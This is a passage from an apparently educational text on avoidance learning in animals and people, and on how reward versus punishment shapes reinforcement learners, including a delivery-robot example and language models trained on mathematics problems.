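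*Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues, 2014) tested whether an animal will work for a safety signal by giving rats two levers. Both prevented shocks equally well, but only one also produced the signal, a five-second sound. The rats pressed that lever more. Their preference followed the sound when the experimenters moved it to the other lever and then back, though only the second shift was significant. The rats still preferred the lever with the sound when there were no shocks to avoid.

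Fernando and colleagues inferred that the sound reinforces a habit of pressing, because the rats didn't seem to press in order to get it. The researchers played the sound to some rats on morphine, which should make it more valuable to them. Later, with no drug and no shocks, these rats pressed more than the controls, but only when pressing produced the sound. If the sound had been their goal, they should have pressed more from the start of the test, before they heard it again.

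Fisher and Urcelay believed their experiment was the first to show quantitatively that safety signals reinforce avoidance in people. Participants saw patches of stripes on a screen. Stripes at certain angles were followed by an unpleasant picture unless the participant pressed the space bar at the right time. A successful press made a coloured shape appear for three seconds. For the test, the experimenters stopped showing the unpleasant picture without telling participants, and introduced two new patches with stripes halfway between the dangerous and the harmless angles. Pressing the space bar during one of the new patches brought up the shape from training.

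People pressed more for the patch that produced the trained shape than for a patch that produced nothing, both online (72 participants) and in the laboratory (41 participants, with a loud tone in place of the picture). This could just mean that people like to see something happen when they press a key, so in another experiment both patches produced shapes, which differed only in colour. The preference disappeared. It returned when the shapes differed in both colour and form, but it was small, with participants earning the trained shape 4.3 times on average and the new one 3.6 times.

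Fisher and Urcelay thought the participants in the colour-only experiment had treated the similar shape as another safety signal, which is plausible because pigeons do the same with similar tones. In their last experiment, participants had to click a mouse instead of pressing a key, and the difference was significant only when the analysis was limited to the first four of eight trials. Together, the experiments are decent evidence that safety signals add something to avoidance in people, but they don't show that avoidance depends on them. In the study by Fernando and colleagues, the rats pressed the silent lever too.

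### What the animal expects

By the 1970s psychologists had become more willing to credit animals with expectations. Seligman and Johnston (1973) proposed that a dog jumps to avoid a shock because it prefers no shock to a shock, and expects a shock if it stays but none if it jumps. In their theory, the absence of a shock doesn't need to reinforce jumping, because it only confirms what the dog expected.

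This makes good sense of the dogs that wouldn't stop. A dog that jumps every time never finds out what would happen if it stayed. The arithmetic of belief gives the same result. Let p be how likely the dog thinks it is that the buzzer is now harmless, and let q be the chance that it would get through one trial unhurt, without jumping, if the buzzer were still dangerous. After one such trial, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

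p / (p + q × (1 − p))

With p = 10% and q = 20%, if the dog stayed put, one harmless trial would raise the probability that the buzzer is safe to about 36%, a second to 74%, and a third to 93%. But if the dog jumps, it expects no shock whether the buzzer is dangerous or not, so q is 1 and p stays at 10% however many times it jumps. Jumping keeps the dog from learning about the buzzer, just as inaction kept the cautious agents in the theorems from learning about the actions they declined.

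The theory also explains why *response prevention* weakens avoidance. If the experimenter blocks the way over the barrier, the animal has to stay with the signal and discovers that no shock comes, so it has less reason to jump when it can do so again. Turning off the shocks without blocking the jump doesn't have this effect. In laboratory studies, people who can still perform the avoidance response while the danger is gone also tend to go on fearing the signal afterwards.

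But Seligman and Johnston said little about how expectations and fear are connected, and Krypotos and colleagues pointed out that their theory leaves an observation by Solomon, Kamin and Wynne unexplained. When the experimenters stopped a calm, practised dog from jumping, its fear came back. In Lovibond's expectancy model, fear follows from expecting harm. The dog is calm because it expects to jump and so expects no shock. When it can't jump, it expects a shock again, so its fear returns. Lovibond also assumed that the animal learns explicit knowledge, the kind a person could state. This assumption helps explain avoidance in people, who can gain such knowledge from instructions, but it is debatable whether rats have any.

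De Houwer and colleagues tested what people think an avoidance response does. Signals A and B always came before a shock, and C did so half the time. Pressing one key cancelled the shock after A, and pressing another cancelled the shock after B. Then the experimenters made the first key itself bring shocks. When participants later rated how likely a shock was, they still thought that pressing this key protected them after A. So they had learned that the key suspended the rule "A means shock", not that the key itself was safe. They also expected each key to work more on the other key's signal than on C, but later experiments suggested that this was because C had come with fewer shocks to begin with.

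Both expectancy theories treat all responses alike, but animals learn some avoidance responses more easily than others. Rats learn much faster to avoid a shock by running than by rearing up, probably because running is one of the innate defence reactions that the psychologist Robert Bolles described. Some avoidance also seems to need no knowledge of its consequences. Krypotos and colleagues showed people a shape that always came before a shock, then removed the electrodes and asked them to make approach and avoidance movements on a screen. People were quicker to avoid that shape and approach a harmless one than to do the reverse, even though their movements could not cause or prevent a shock.

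### Avoidance as a prediction error

Computer scientists arrived at something like Mowrer's theory from another direction. In the simple learner of the delivery-robot example, a prediction error compares an estimate with a final outcome. *Temporal-difference* learning doesn't wait that long. It compares the value of a state with the value of the next one, plus any reward received on the way:

prediction error = reward + value of the next state − value of the present state

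Suppose a rat has had enough shocks for the tone to be worth −1, while the safe side of the box is worth 0. When the rat jumps to the safe side, nothing happens, so its reward is 0. But the prediction error, ignoring discounting, is 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1, because the rat has gone from a bad situation to a neutral one. This positive error has the same effect on learning as an unexpected reward. The safe side is *better* than where the rat was without being *good*, a distinction that Lloyd and Dayan stressed.

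In an *actor-critic* model, two components learn from this error. The critic estimates how good or bad each state is, and the actor stores how strongly the animal favours each action. Suppose both have a learning rate of 0.5, jumping takes no effort, and the rat starts with no preference for jumping.

| Jump | Value of the tone beforehand | Prediction error | Preference for jumping afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
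| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | −0.125 | +0.125 | 0.938 |

The critic raises the value of the tone with each jump, because the tone now leads to safety. The error therefore shrinks towards zero and the actor learns less and less, but it keeps the preference it has already learned. If we read the tone's negative value as fear, the rat becomes calm and goes on jumping, as Kamin, Brimer and Black found.

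If the shocks are still on, failing to jump restores the fear. Suppose the tone's value is −0.125 after three jumps, and the rat then stays put and gets a shock worth −1. The prediction error is −0.875, and the tone's value falls to about −0.56. The next jump then produces an error of +0.56, which the actor can again learn from.

Maia (2010) developed an actor-critic model of avoidance along these lines, which Krypotos and colleagues described as strongly inspired by Mowrer. The critic corresponds to Mowrer's Pavlovian factor and the actor to his instrumental one. The main improvement on Mowrer's theory is that an avoidance response can persist after the fear that led to it has faded. The model also accommodates safety signals, because a sound that reliably comes before safety can acquire its own value. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) reports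 that Mowrer's basic ideas still guide work on avoidance in psychology.

Brain research offers some support for this account. Lloyd and Dayan reviewed substantial evidence that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons resemble temporal-difference errors when animals learn about rewards. If a jump to safety produces a positive error, dopamine should be involved there too. Fisher and Urcelay cited drug experiments in rats in which the reinforcing effect of a safety signal depended on dopamine.

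The calculation starts with the tone at −1, a value that the animals in these experiments learned from real shocks. After that, an animal can learn a new protective action without suffering any more harm. Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues showed this in a 2008 paper on rodents, which Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues revisited in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018). At first the animals had no way out and got a shock about ten seconds after a light came on. Then, starting on the same trial, the experimenters let them jump to safety and switched off the shocks. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, even though there was no longer a shock to escape. On the temporal-difference account, leaving the light was itself the reward. The result doesn't rule out the shock-rate theory, because from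 the animal's point of view the shocks stopped just when it started jumping.

### Why avoidance lasts, and what ends it

The rodents did stop eventually. After 270 trials they were staying on the old side past the time when the shock used to arrive. To explain this, Moutoussis and colleagues divided the time between the light and the shock into a series of states, one every two seconds. An animal that jumps early visits only the first of these states, so the rest keep their bad values even though the danger has gone. But now and then the animal jumps a little late, passes through one of the later states unharmed, and finds that state less bad than it had estimated. It then lingers there more often, which gives it a chance to learn about the next state. Since jumping takes some effort, the animal jumps later and later and finally not at all.

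Response prevention speeds this up by forcing the simulated animal through every state in turn. Moutoussis and colleagues found that it only has to weaken the bad values enough for the animal to start staying on its own. Ordinary experience then removes what is left of them. Exposure with response prevention is the first-line treatment in England for adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

The preference for jumping never falls by itself in the table above, but a different learning rule could let it decay. In *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014) simulated rats that press a lever to prevent shocks. Their rule moves the strength of an action towards the latest prediction error. When the error is zero, each press shrinks the strength by half a percent, so it halves after about 138 presses. The habit therefore appears persistent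 but eventually undergoes extinction.

Myers and colleagues compared ordinary laboratory rats with Wistar Kyoto rats, an inbred strain used to study vulnerability to anxiety. The Wistar Kyoto rats learn to avoid faster and stop more slowly. Ordinary rats avoid less at the start of each session than they did at the end of the previous one, a pattern called *warm-up*. This happens even in extinction sessions, so they keep testing, by accident, whether the shocks are still on. Wistar Kyoto rats don't show warm-up and avoid from the first trial, which Myers and colleagues suggested may contribute to their slow extinction. In the simulation, they could make one strain behave like the other by changing three settings: how readily the animal tries something new, how strongly it repeats what it did before, and how fast it learns to predict outcomes.

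Making an animal give up something each time it avoids a harm should also help, since it then has a reason to skip some responses. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. When a tone sounded, the rats could step onto a platform to avoid a shock, but they couldn't reach the lever from there. Each of these rats had a partner that heard the same tones and got the same shocks but couldn't prevent them. Each group had about a dozen rats, and the experimenters repeated the comparison three times with variations.

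López-Moraga and colleagues expected a history of control to help the rats recover from their fear, and a platform that stayed available to hinder recovery. They found no clear sign of either effect. Both groups lost their fear at similar rates, apart from a few differences that didn't recur from one experiment to the next. In the two experiments where the platform was present, the rats used it significantly less after a single session without shocks, unlike dogs that jump indefinitely. They suggested that the rats’ behavior differed because staying on the platform meant losing food. This fits the temporal-difference account well, because a rat that leaves the platform to eat learns that the tone is harmless. However, they didn't run a comparison group that could avoid shocks without losing food, so this explanation remains an inference.

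Giving avoidance a downside doesn't always have this effect. In *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* (2025), healthy volunteers kept avoiding abdominal pain even when doing so exposed them to unpredictable pain. In the five virtual-reality experiments of *The CogLearn Toolkit for Unity* (2025), people kept their distance from a threatening object, and in several of the experiments some avoidance remained after the threat had ended and the experimenters had told participants to approach. In *Mild concussion impairs extinction of avoidance and alters respective brain circuits* (2026), which used the same sort of platform task, rats with a mild head injury had more trouble giving up the platform over three days of harmless tones.

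Human anxiety is harder to explain than avoidance in these animals, because it often grows without any new harm. Moutoussis and colleagues argued that avoidance alone can't be responsible. It can stop a person from learning that a situation is safe, but whenever the person faces the situation and nothing bad happens, the belief in danger should weaken at least a little. They suggested that anxious people count these occasions as near misses, and so as evidence of danger. For example, someone who fears ridicule in coffee shops goes to one with a friend, feels anxious, and comes away thinking that something terrible almost happened. This is still a hypothesis, and they proposed testing it with a version of a slot-machine experiment in which the near misses are large losses that the player narrowly escapes.

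## How do animals and people avoid dangers they have never met?

A laboratory rat can survive several shocks while it learns to avoid them, but a wild mouse rarely gets several chances to escape a fox. In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), Robert Bolles used this fact to argue against theories that rely on reinforcement, such as Mowrer's two-factor theory. An animal that could learn about predators only by being caught would not live to use the lesson. If each untested way of escaping worked half the time, only about 3% of animals would survive five attacks. Fanselow (2018), in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*, argued that natural selection can't favour trial and error when a single failure ends an animal's chance of having more offspring, so it must have favoured something faster.

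### Defences that need no practice

Bolles proposed that a frightened animal falls back on a small set of inborn responses, including fleeing, freezing and fighting, which he called *species-specific defence reactions*. A rat doesn't have to discover that running works, because it inherits the response from ancestors that survived by running. It only has to learn which signals mean danger, and fear then triggers the response. As Krypotos and colleagues explained, Bolles thought such responses need no reinforcement.

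This would explain why rats learn to avoid a shock faster by running than by rearing up, and why they are slow to learn to avoid it by pressing a lever. A rat that expects a shock tends to freeze, and it can't press while frozen. *Phasic dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens* reports an experiment in which different cues signalled food, a shock that the rat could prevent by pressing a lever, or neither. In nine of the sessions, the rats pressed less after the shock cue than after the neutral one.

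Rats do eventually learn to press the bar. Bolles argued that a frightened rat first tries its inborn defences, and when the shock comes anyway and punishes them, it tries other behaviour. But his theory has trouble explaining why rats learn to press faster if pressing opens the way to a safe place than if it only cancels the shock. This difference suggests that reaching safety reinforces the response after all. Fear also comes in degrees, and Bolles didn't settle how frightened an animal has to be before its choices narrow.

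People have a similar bias. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, described models that add it to ordinary learning from consequences:

value of acting = learned value of acting + π × value of the situation

Here π measures how strongly the situation itself biases a person towards or away from acting. For example, a person may have learned that pressing a button is worth −0.2 and not pressing is worth −0.4, which makes pressing the better choice. If the situation is threatening, with a value of −1, and π is 0.3, the value of pressing drops to −0.5 and the person does nothing. When the harm is already present, the bias reverses and people become more inclined to act. Both biases suit an animal that should keep still while a predator is searching and run once it attacks, but they are a handicap when the opposite response would be better.

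According to Fanselow's theory of *predatory imminence*, an animal's choice of defence depends on how close it is to fatal contact, in probability and time as well as distance. Gazelles, for example, let hyenas come closer than they let cheetahs before fleeing. When no predator is around but one might appear, an animal can still behave flexibly, for instance by rearranging its meals to spend less time in a dangerous feeding ground while eating as much as before. Once it has met the predator, it has no time to experiment and falls back on inborn responses.

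### Recognising a danger the first time

An inborn way of escaping is useful only if the animal knows when to use it, and some of this knowledge seems to be inborn too. Unlike the delivery robot at the top of the stairs, rats are wary of heights and open spaces. In a raised maze with one walled arm and two open ones, a rat that has explored the open arms a few times tends to stay in the walled one, even though it hasn't fallen.

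Smell provides more specific evidence. In *Pyrazine Analogues Are Active Components of Wolf Urine That Induce Avoidance*, Osada, Kurihara and colleagues (2013) put laboratory mice in a Y-shaped maze with wolf urine in one arm and water in the other. The mice spent 62% to 70% of their time on the water side, compared with 49% when both arms held water. They also froze more when they smelled the urine. Three compounds called pyrazines caused much of the effect.

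Osada, Miyazono and Kashiwayanagi (2014), in *Pyrazine analogs are active components of wolf urine that induce avoidance*, then tested these compounds on deer in a park in Hokkaido, where wolves have been extinct for about a century. They laid out four piles of corn and put the scent around two of them. In the first five minutes, an average of about two deer gathered at each scented pile and about six at each unscented one, and the scented piles continued to attract fewer deer for the full 15 minutes.

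The deer also raised their tails in alarm more often at the scented piles, and some of the females leapt back or fled. This suggests fear, though the deer might have just disliked a strong smell, since the other piles had no added scent. A later experiment separated dislike from fear in rats. *Pyrazine analogues from wolf urine induced unlearned fear in rats* (Kashiwayanagi, Miyazono and Osada, 2017) reports that rats avoided both the wolf compounds and a mixture of floral and fruity scents, but only the wolf compounds made them freeze.

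Field studies of moose are less clear about whether animals must learn to react to a predator's scent. Moose in Wyoming, where wolves and grizzly bears had been absent for 60 to 75 years, reacted less to the scent of these predators than moose in mainland Alaska did, as expected if the reaction is learned. But moose in another region without predators were as vigilant as the Alaskan moose when they smelled wolf. Krypotos and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had demonstrated inborn avoidance of this kind in people.

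Fanselow doubted that animals inherit much knowledge of particular predators, because describing every threat in all its forms would take too much genetic code. He also distrusted the usual evidence for such knowledge, which is that an animal reacts with fear the first time it meets something. Rats freeze after their first electric shock because they fear the box, which they have just learned to connect with the shock. For years researchers took the freezing to be an inborn reaction to the shock itself. But a rat that is shocked the moment it enters the box doesn't freeze, because it hasn't had time to take in its surroundings. Likewise, rats freeze in response to a cat only if the cat arrives after they do.

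An animal can learn to fear something within seconds of first meeting it. In experiments that Fanselow described, rats looking for food defended themselves the first time a motorised Lego robot surged at them, even though evolution can't have prepared them for such a robot.

This is good evidence for fast learning, but such learning needs a trigger, such as pain or a sudden rush, and the animal must survive the first few seconds. The scent experiments are harder to explain this way, because the mice and deer encountered only the smell. Animals probably have both a few inborn alarm responses and a learning system fast enough to cover much of what those responses miss.

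### Taste and sickness

Evolution can also influence what an animal learns from a harm it survives. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, let rats lick a spout that gave sweetened water and set off a light and a noise. They then made some of the rats ill and shocked others, and later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the sweet taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. Psychologists call this the *Garcia effect*.

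Neither group of rats could have worked out from the evidence which cue to link to the harm, because taste, light and noise had all come before it. The rats behaved as if they already knew that sickness comes from food and pain from something they can see or hear. They can also connect a taste with an illness that begins four to six hours later, a delay too long for other kinds of learning. A rat without this bias would have to test everything it had met that day, and some of the tests would poison it again.

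Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, identified a better objection, that the experiment had no control groups. Illness might make rats temporarily wary of any new taste, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, even if they had not learned to associate these cues with illness or shock.

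Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon wear off. To rule them out, they gave rats either a light or a sweet taste, followed once by either illness or shock. The next day they gave each rat the other harm, so that every rat had experienced both. Four days later, the rats strongly avoided a taste that had come before illness or a light that had come before shock, but showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations. The Garcia effect is therefore well established, but a rat must still get ill once before it learns to avoid a taste.

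### Are people prepared to fear snakes?

In *Phobias and Preparedness* (first published in 1971), Seligman (2016) applied the same idea to human fears. Phobias often begin after a single experience, resist reasoning, and concern a fairly small set of things. People commonly develop phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but rarely of hammers or electrical outlets, which may be at least as likely to hurt them today. Seligman explained this by *preparedness*, an inherited readiness to quickly learn certain fears because they protected our ancestors. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Öhman and Mineka (2001) later proposed that people have an evolved fear module, centred on a brain region called the amygdala, that reacts automatically to ancient threats and is hard to overrule by thinking.

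Much of the human evidence comes from experiments in which people see pictures of snakes or flowers followed by shocks. The experimenters then stop the shocks and measure sweating to see how long the fear lasts. In early experiments by Öhman's group, the fear lasted longer for snakes and spiders. Later results were much less consistent, and a review counted only 10 statistically significant results in 27 tests.

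In *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice replied that counting successes is misleading when most studies were too small. He reanalysed the figures and concluded that the effect is probably real but much weaker than it first appeared. A typical study had 54 participants, and a study of that size would detect an effect that weak only 27% to 54% of the time. He thought preparedness might be too weak to explain phobias, and that only large, preregistered experiments could settle the question.

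Even a reliable effect wouldn't prove that the bias is inherited, because everyone in these experiments has grown up hearing about snakes. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) cited experiments with pictures of guns pointed at the viewer as evidence against ancient threats having a special advantage over modern ones. A better test would use subjects who have never seen or heard of a snake.

### Learning by watching

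Most monkeys raised in a laboratory aren't afraid of snakes at first. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, showed 22 of these monkeys videotapes of another monkey behaving fearfully. They had filmed that monkey reacting to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the tapes so that one group saw it apparently terrified of a toy snake and the other saw exactly the same behaviour directed at artificial flowers. Each observer could watch nearly two and a half hours of fearful behaviour over 12 sessions.

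Cook and Mineka put food behind a toy snake or some flowers and timed how long each monkey took to reach over for it, both before and after the monkeys watched the tapes. At first, both groups reached quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as retreating or grimacing. Those that had watched the flower tapes still reached quickly over flowers.

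In another experiment, monkeys learned that flowers signalled food as readily as they learned that snakes did, so the flowers weren't too dull to notice. In a second experiment by Cook and Mineka, with 20 monkeys, the animals came to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. This is better evidence for preparedness than the human experiments, because the monkeys had no earlier experience of the objects and the two groups saw identical fear. But it covers only a few objects and doesn't show how strong the bias is in people.

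Monkeys can also learn to fear snakes quickly by watching other monkeys. In an experiment with a similar design, Mineka and Cook found that one session was enough. Monkeys that learn the fear this way can pass it on. One of the two monkeys on the videotapes had grown up in a laboratory and learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey.

### Learning from words and categories

People can learn about a danger without meeting it or seeing anyone react to it. Krypotos and colleagues cited work by Rachman and by Olsson and Phelps on the different ways people acquire fears. A child may come to fear dogs after being bitten, after seeing someone else shrink from a dog, or after hearing that dogs often attack people. The last of these is learning by *instruction*, and a language model could learn about harm from text in the same way.

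A person can even fear something that nobody has warned them about, if they have learned to group it with something dangerous. In an experiment that Krypotos and colleagues described, Augustson and Dougher first taught people to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups. The participants saw one symbol, chose a match for it from three others, and read "correct" or "wrong" on the screen. The first group was A1, B1, C1 and D1, and the second was A2, B2, C2 and D2.

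The experimenters then gave a shock after B1 but not after B2, and let participants avoid shocks by pressing a button. Participants pressed more for B1 than for B2. They also pressed more for C1 and D1 than for C2 and D2, although no shock had ever followed C1 or D1. This is *symbolic generalisation*, in which people extend caution to things in the same learned category rather than to things that are physically similar. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

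A category can therefore partly replace the distance used in the theorems about cautious agents. Someone who learns that a liquid is a poison can avoid it without tasting it, whatever it looks like. But the method works only as well as the category predicts danger. In this experiment the groups were arbitrary and C1 and D1 were harmless, so the extra button presses achieved nothing.

### How inherited and borrowed caution goes wrong

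Animals that avoid dangers without testing them usually have some false alarms, but they are often still better off. Suppose that running from a rustle uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, that a wolf attack does harm equal to losing 1,000 units, and that one rustle in 500 is a wolf. Staying put then loses the animal an average of 2 units, compared with 1 for running. The animal should therefore run every time, even though 499 of every 500 rustles are harmless. The deer in Hokkaido may have reacted to a false alarm, since pyrazines also give roasted foods their aroma and some are used as food flavourings.

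Inherited caution evolves against dangers that were common in a species' past, so it is least useful against new ones. It can even interfere with learning. In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, sweet water came before the shock, yet the shocked rats learned little about the taste. Similarly, the rats that froze beside a lever were using a defence that evolved against older threats. A delivery robot has no evolutionary past, so it starts with only the caution its designers built in.

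Animals and people can learn about newer dangers through observation, which requires a companion to watch, or instruction, which requires a shared language. Both methods pass on mistakes as easily as knowledge. Cook and Mineka's monkeys, for example, learned to fear a rubber toy. Their resistance to fearing flowers protected them from one wrong lesson, but it might also make them slow to learn from a companion that was right about an unfamiliar danger. People can use words to warn each other about anything, which makes instruction more useful against new threats but also makes false warnings easier to spread.

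Experience might correct some of these mistakes. In the survey behind *Fear inoculation among snake experts*, people who handled snakes reported less fear of them than people who didn't, and those who had been bitten also reported less. The survey can't show that contact reduced their fear, because people who fear snakes less may be more likely to work with them. But someone who always keeps away from snakes, like the dogs that went on jumping the barrier, can't find out how much of the fear is justified.

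## Does it matter whether an agent is punished for harm or rewarded for safe conduct?

A delivery robot could lose a point whenever it does something harmful, or gain a point whenever it does something safe. If the robot runs forever, both schemes have the same best policy, but the choice of scheme still affects what the robot tries while it learns that policy. If the episode can end early, the two schemes can also have different best policies.

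### Why it might make no difference

Suppose one scheme pays 0 for a safe step and −1 for a harmful one, and another pays 1 and 0. The second scheme is the first with 1 added to every reward. In an endless task, adding a constant c to every reward adds the same amount to every return:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Adding a constant c = 1 to the reward at every step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, raises every policy's return by 10, so the best policy stays the same. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either. On this view, whether a signal counts as a reward or a punishment depends only on where the designers set zero.

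### When an episode can end

Now suppose the goal is 20 steps away. The designers subtract 1 point per step so that the robot takes a short route, and 10 points for a fall down the stairs, which ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, reaching the goal scores −20 and falling immediately scores −10, so the best policy is to drive down the stairs. The penalty for falling makes the goal the better choice only when it is fewer than 10 steps away.

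If the designers add 1 to every reward, each step gives a reward of 0 and a fall gives −9, so the robot should go to the goal. If they add 2, each step gives a reward of 1, and the robot should drive in circles forever, because reaching the goal would end the rewards. The constant matters here because it is added at every step, so its total is larger in longer episodes.

Heavy discounting can hide the problem. With γ = 0.9, the penalties for the 20 steps total about 8.8, less than the penalty for the fall. With γ = 0.99, they total about 18, and falling is the better choice again.

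The equivalence holds again if the robot keeps receiving the constant after the episode ends, because falling then no longer stops the penalty for each step. But reaching the goal doesn't stop it either, so the robot has no incentive to hurry. The designers could instead make the penalty for a fall larger than the total step penalty for the longest possible trip, or count harm separately from reward.

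### Untried actions

Suppose the robot's value estimates all start at 0, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action, it moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It starts by waiting in the corridor, which is safe. If the reward for waiting is +1, the estimate rises to 0.1, which is higher than the 0 for the stairwell, so the robot keeps waiting. If the reward is −1, the estimate falls to −0.1, and the robot switches to something it hasn't tried, which could be the stairwell.

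The robot's behavior here depends on how the reward compares with the starting estimates. If every estimate started at −20, a robot that got −1 for waiting would stay where it was, because −1 at every step forever is worth −10 when γ is 0.9, which is still better than −20.

Wiewiora and colleagues showed in 2003 that, for learners that keep their estimates in a table, certain changes to the reward are equivalent to different starting estimates. Sun and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks. Adding a constant b to every reward has the same effect as lowering all the starting estimates by b / (1 − γ), so it makes the learner more cautious, and subtracting a constant makes it more exploratory. In a maze with a reward only in the far corner, subtracting a constant helped the learner more than a standard method that gives a bonus for visiting rarely seen places. When the learner had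 only a fixed record of past behaviour and couldn't try actions itself, adding a constant improved the results and subtracting one made them worse.

Sun and colleagues also found that a popular curiosity bonus could discourage exploration. The bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, but at first nearly everything is unfamiliar, so the agent gets the bonus whatever it does. This raises the value of the actions it has tried above the starting value of untried actions. The bonus helped once they shifted it below zero.

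Rewarding safe actions therefore gives some protection against untried dangers, but it also keeps the agent from trying useful actions. A robot that earns +1 for waiting will never find the shortcut past the kitchen. The protection fails if the robot sometimes acts at random, as under epsilon-greedy. It also depends on untried actions keeping their low value estimates. A neural network that has learned that corridors lead to high rewards might give a high estimate to a stairwell that looks like a corridor.

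### Where the probability goes

Some agents, including language models, choose among actions by probability instead of always taking the one with the highest estimate. The policy gives each action a score, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an action = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all actions

Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trainer punishes the first one. The standard update lowers the first action's logit in proportion to one minus its probability (0.4) and raises each of the other logits in proportion to that action's own probability (0.3 and 0.1). Rewarding the first action moves the logits by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The table shows the results for a single large step.

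| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After punishing the first action | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% |
| After rewarding the first action | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| After punishing the third action | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |

If the third action leads to the stairwell, punishing the robot for the first action, a harmless detour, makes a fall more likely, even though nobody has rewarded falling. Rewarding the detour makes a fall less likely. The punishment only indicates that one action is bad, and the probabilities the policy already assigns to the other actions determine which of them become more likely.

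The last row shows that punishing one action doesn't always make the others more likely. When the trainer punishes the unlikely third action, the second also becomes less likely, and the first gains the probability that both lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*. It proves that the most likely of the unpunished outputs always becomes more likely, and that the effect is stronger when the punished output was less likely to begin with. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that squeezing is one reason language models stop finding new solutions to mathematics problems as training goes on.

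Punishing an agent for the action it usually takes pushes it to try others. Punishing it for a rare lapse pushes it back towards its usual actions, which is useful if those are safe.

### Language models that learn only from mistakes

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much a language model can learn from punishment alone. By "negative reinforcement" they meant lowering the probability of wrong answers, which psychologists would call punishment. They trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model made eight attempts at a problem, and a program marked every attempt right or wrong. One version of each model learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. For comparison, they trained versions with PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms that learn from both.

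They measured the results by *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find the answer at all. These are the scores of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of test problems:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
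| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

On MATH, the punished model became almost as accurate as the models that learned from both kinds of answer, and it could still solve as wide a range of problems as before. The rewarded model also became more accurate, but it could no longer solve some problems that it used to solve occasionally. This happens because, under softmax, rewarding one answer takes probability away from every other answer, including other correct ones. The AIME results show the same pattern, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is just two problems.

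Punishment worked because the models already assigned some probability to the right answers. Zhu and colleagues say the training refined the models' existing knowledge and didn't introduce entirely new behaviour. They got slightly better results overall when they kept the rewards but gave them a tenth of the weight.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) later tested three models, with less favourable results. For one from the same family as in the table, learning only from wrong answers gave about the same Pass@32 as learning from both right and wrong answers, but raised the reward less. A second model got worse at reasoning whether it learned only from right answers or only from wrong ones. The third made no steady progress when it learned only from wrong answers, and it eventually produced garbled text because punishment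 kept moving probability away from likely words and some of it ended up on nonsense. When the same model learned only from right answers, it began to guess instead of working through the problems.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues from results like those of Zhu and colleagues that specifying what an AI system should avoid is more efficient than specifying what it should do, because people can write down a list of errors but not a list of good answers. But the garbled text shows that ruling out errors isn't enough if the model has no good answers to give instead. Outside mathematics, a list of errors may also be impossible to write, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of the power grid. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the effect of one punishment, as in the softmax table, may not describe a whole training run in which rewards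 and punishments interact.

### How people learn from "right" and "wrong"

The psychologist Edward Thorndike came to almost the opposite conclusion about people. He first held that a satisfying result strengthens the tendency to repeat an action and an annoying result weakens it. In *The Fundamentals of Learning* (1932), he largely gave up the second claim, about annoying results. In his experiments, people guessed the meaning of an unfamiliar word from five choices and then heard "right" or "wrong". Hearing "right" made them much more likely to repeat a choice, but hearing "wrong" did little to stop them from repeating it.

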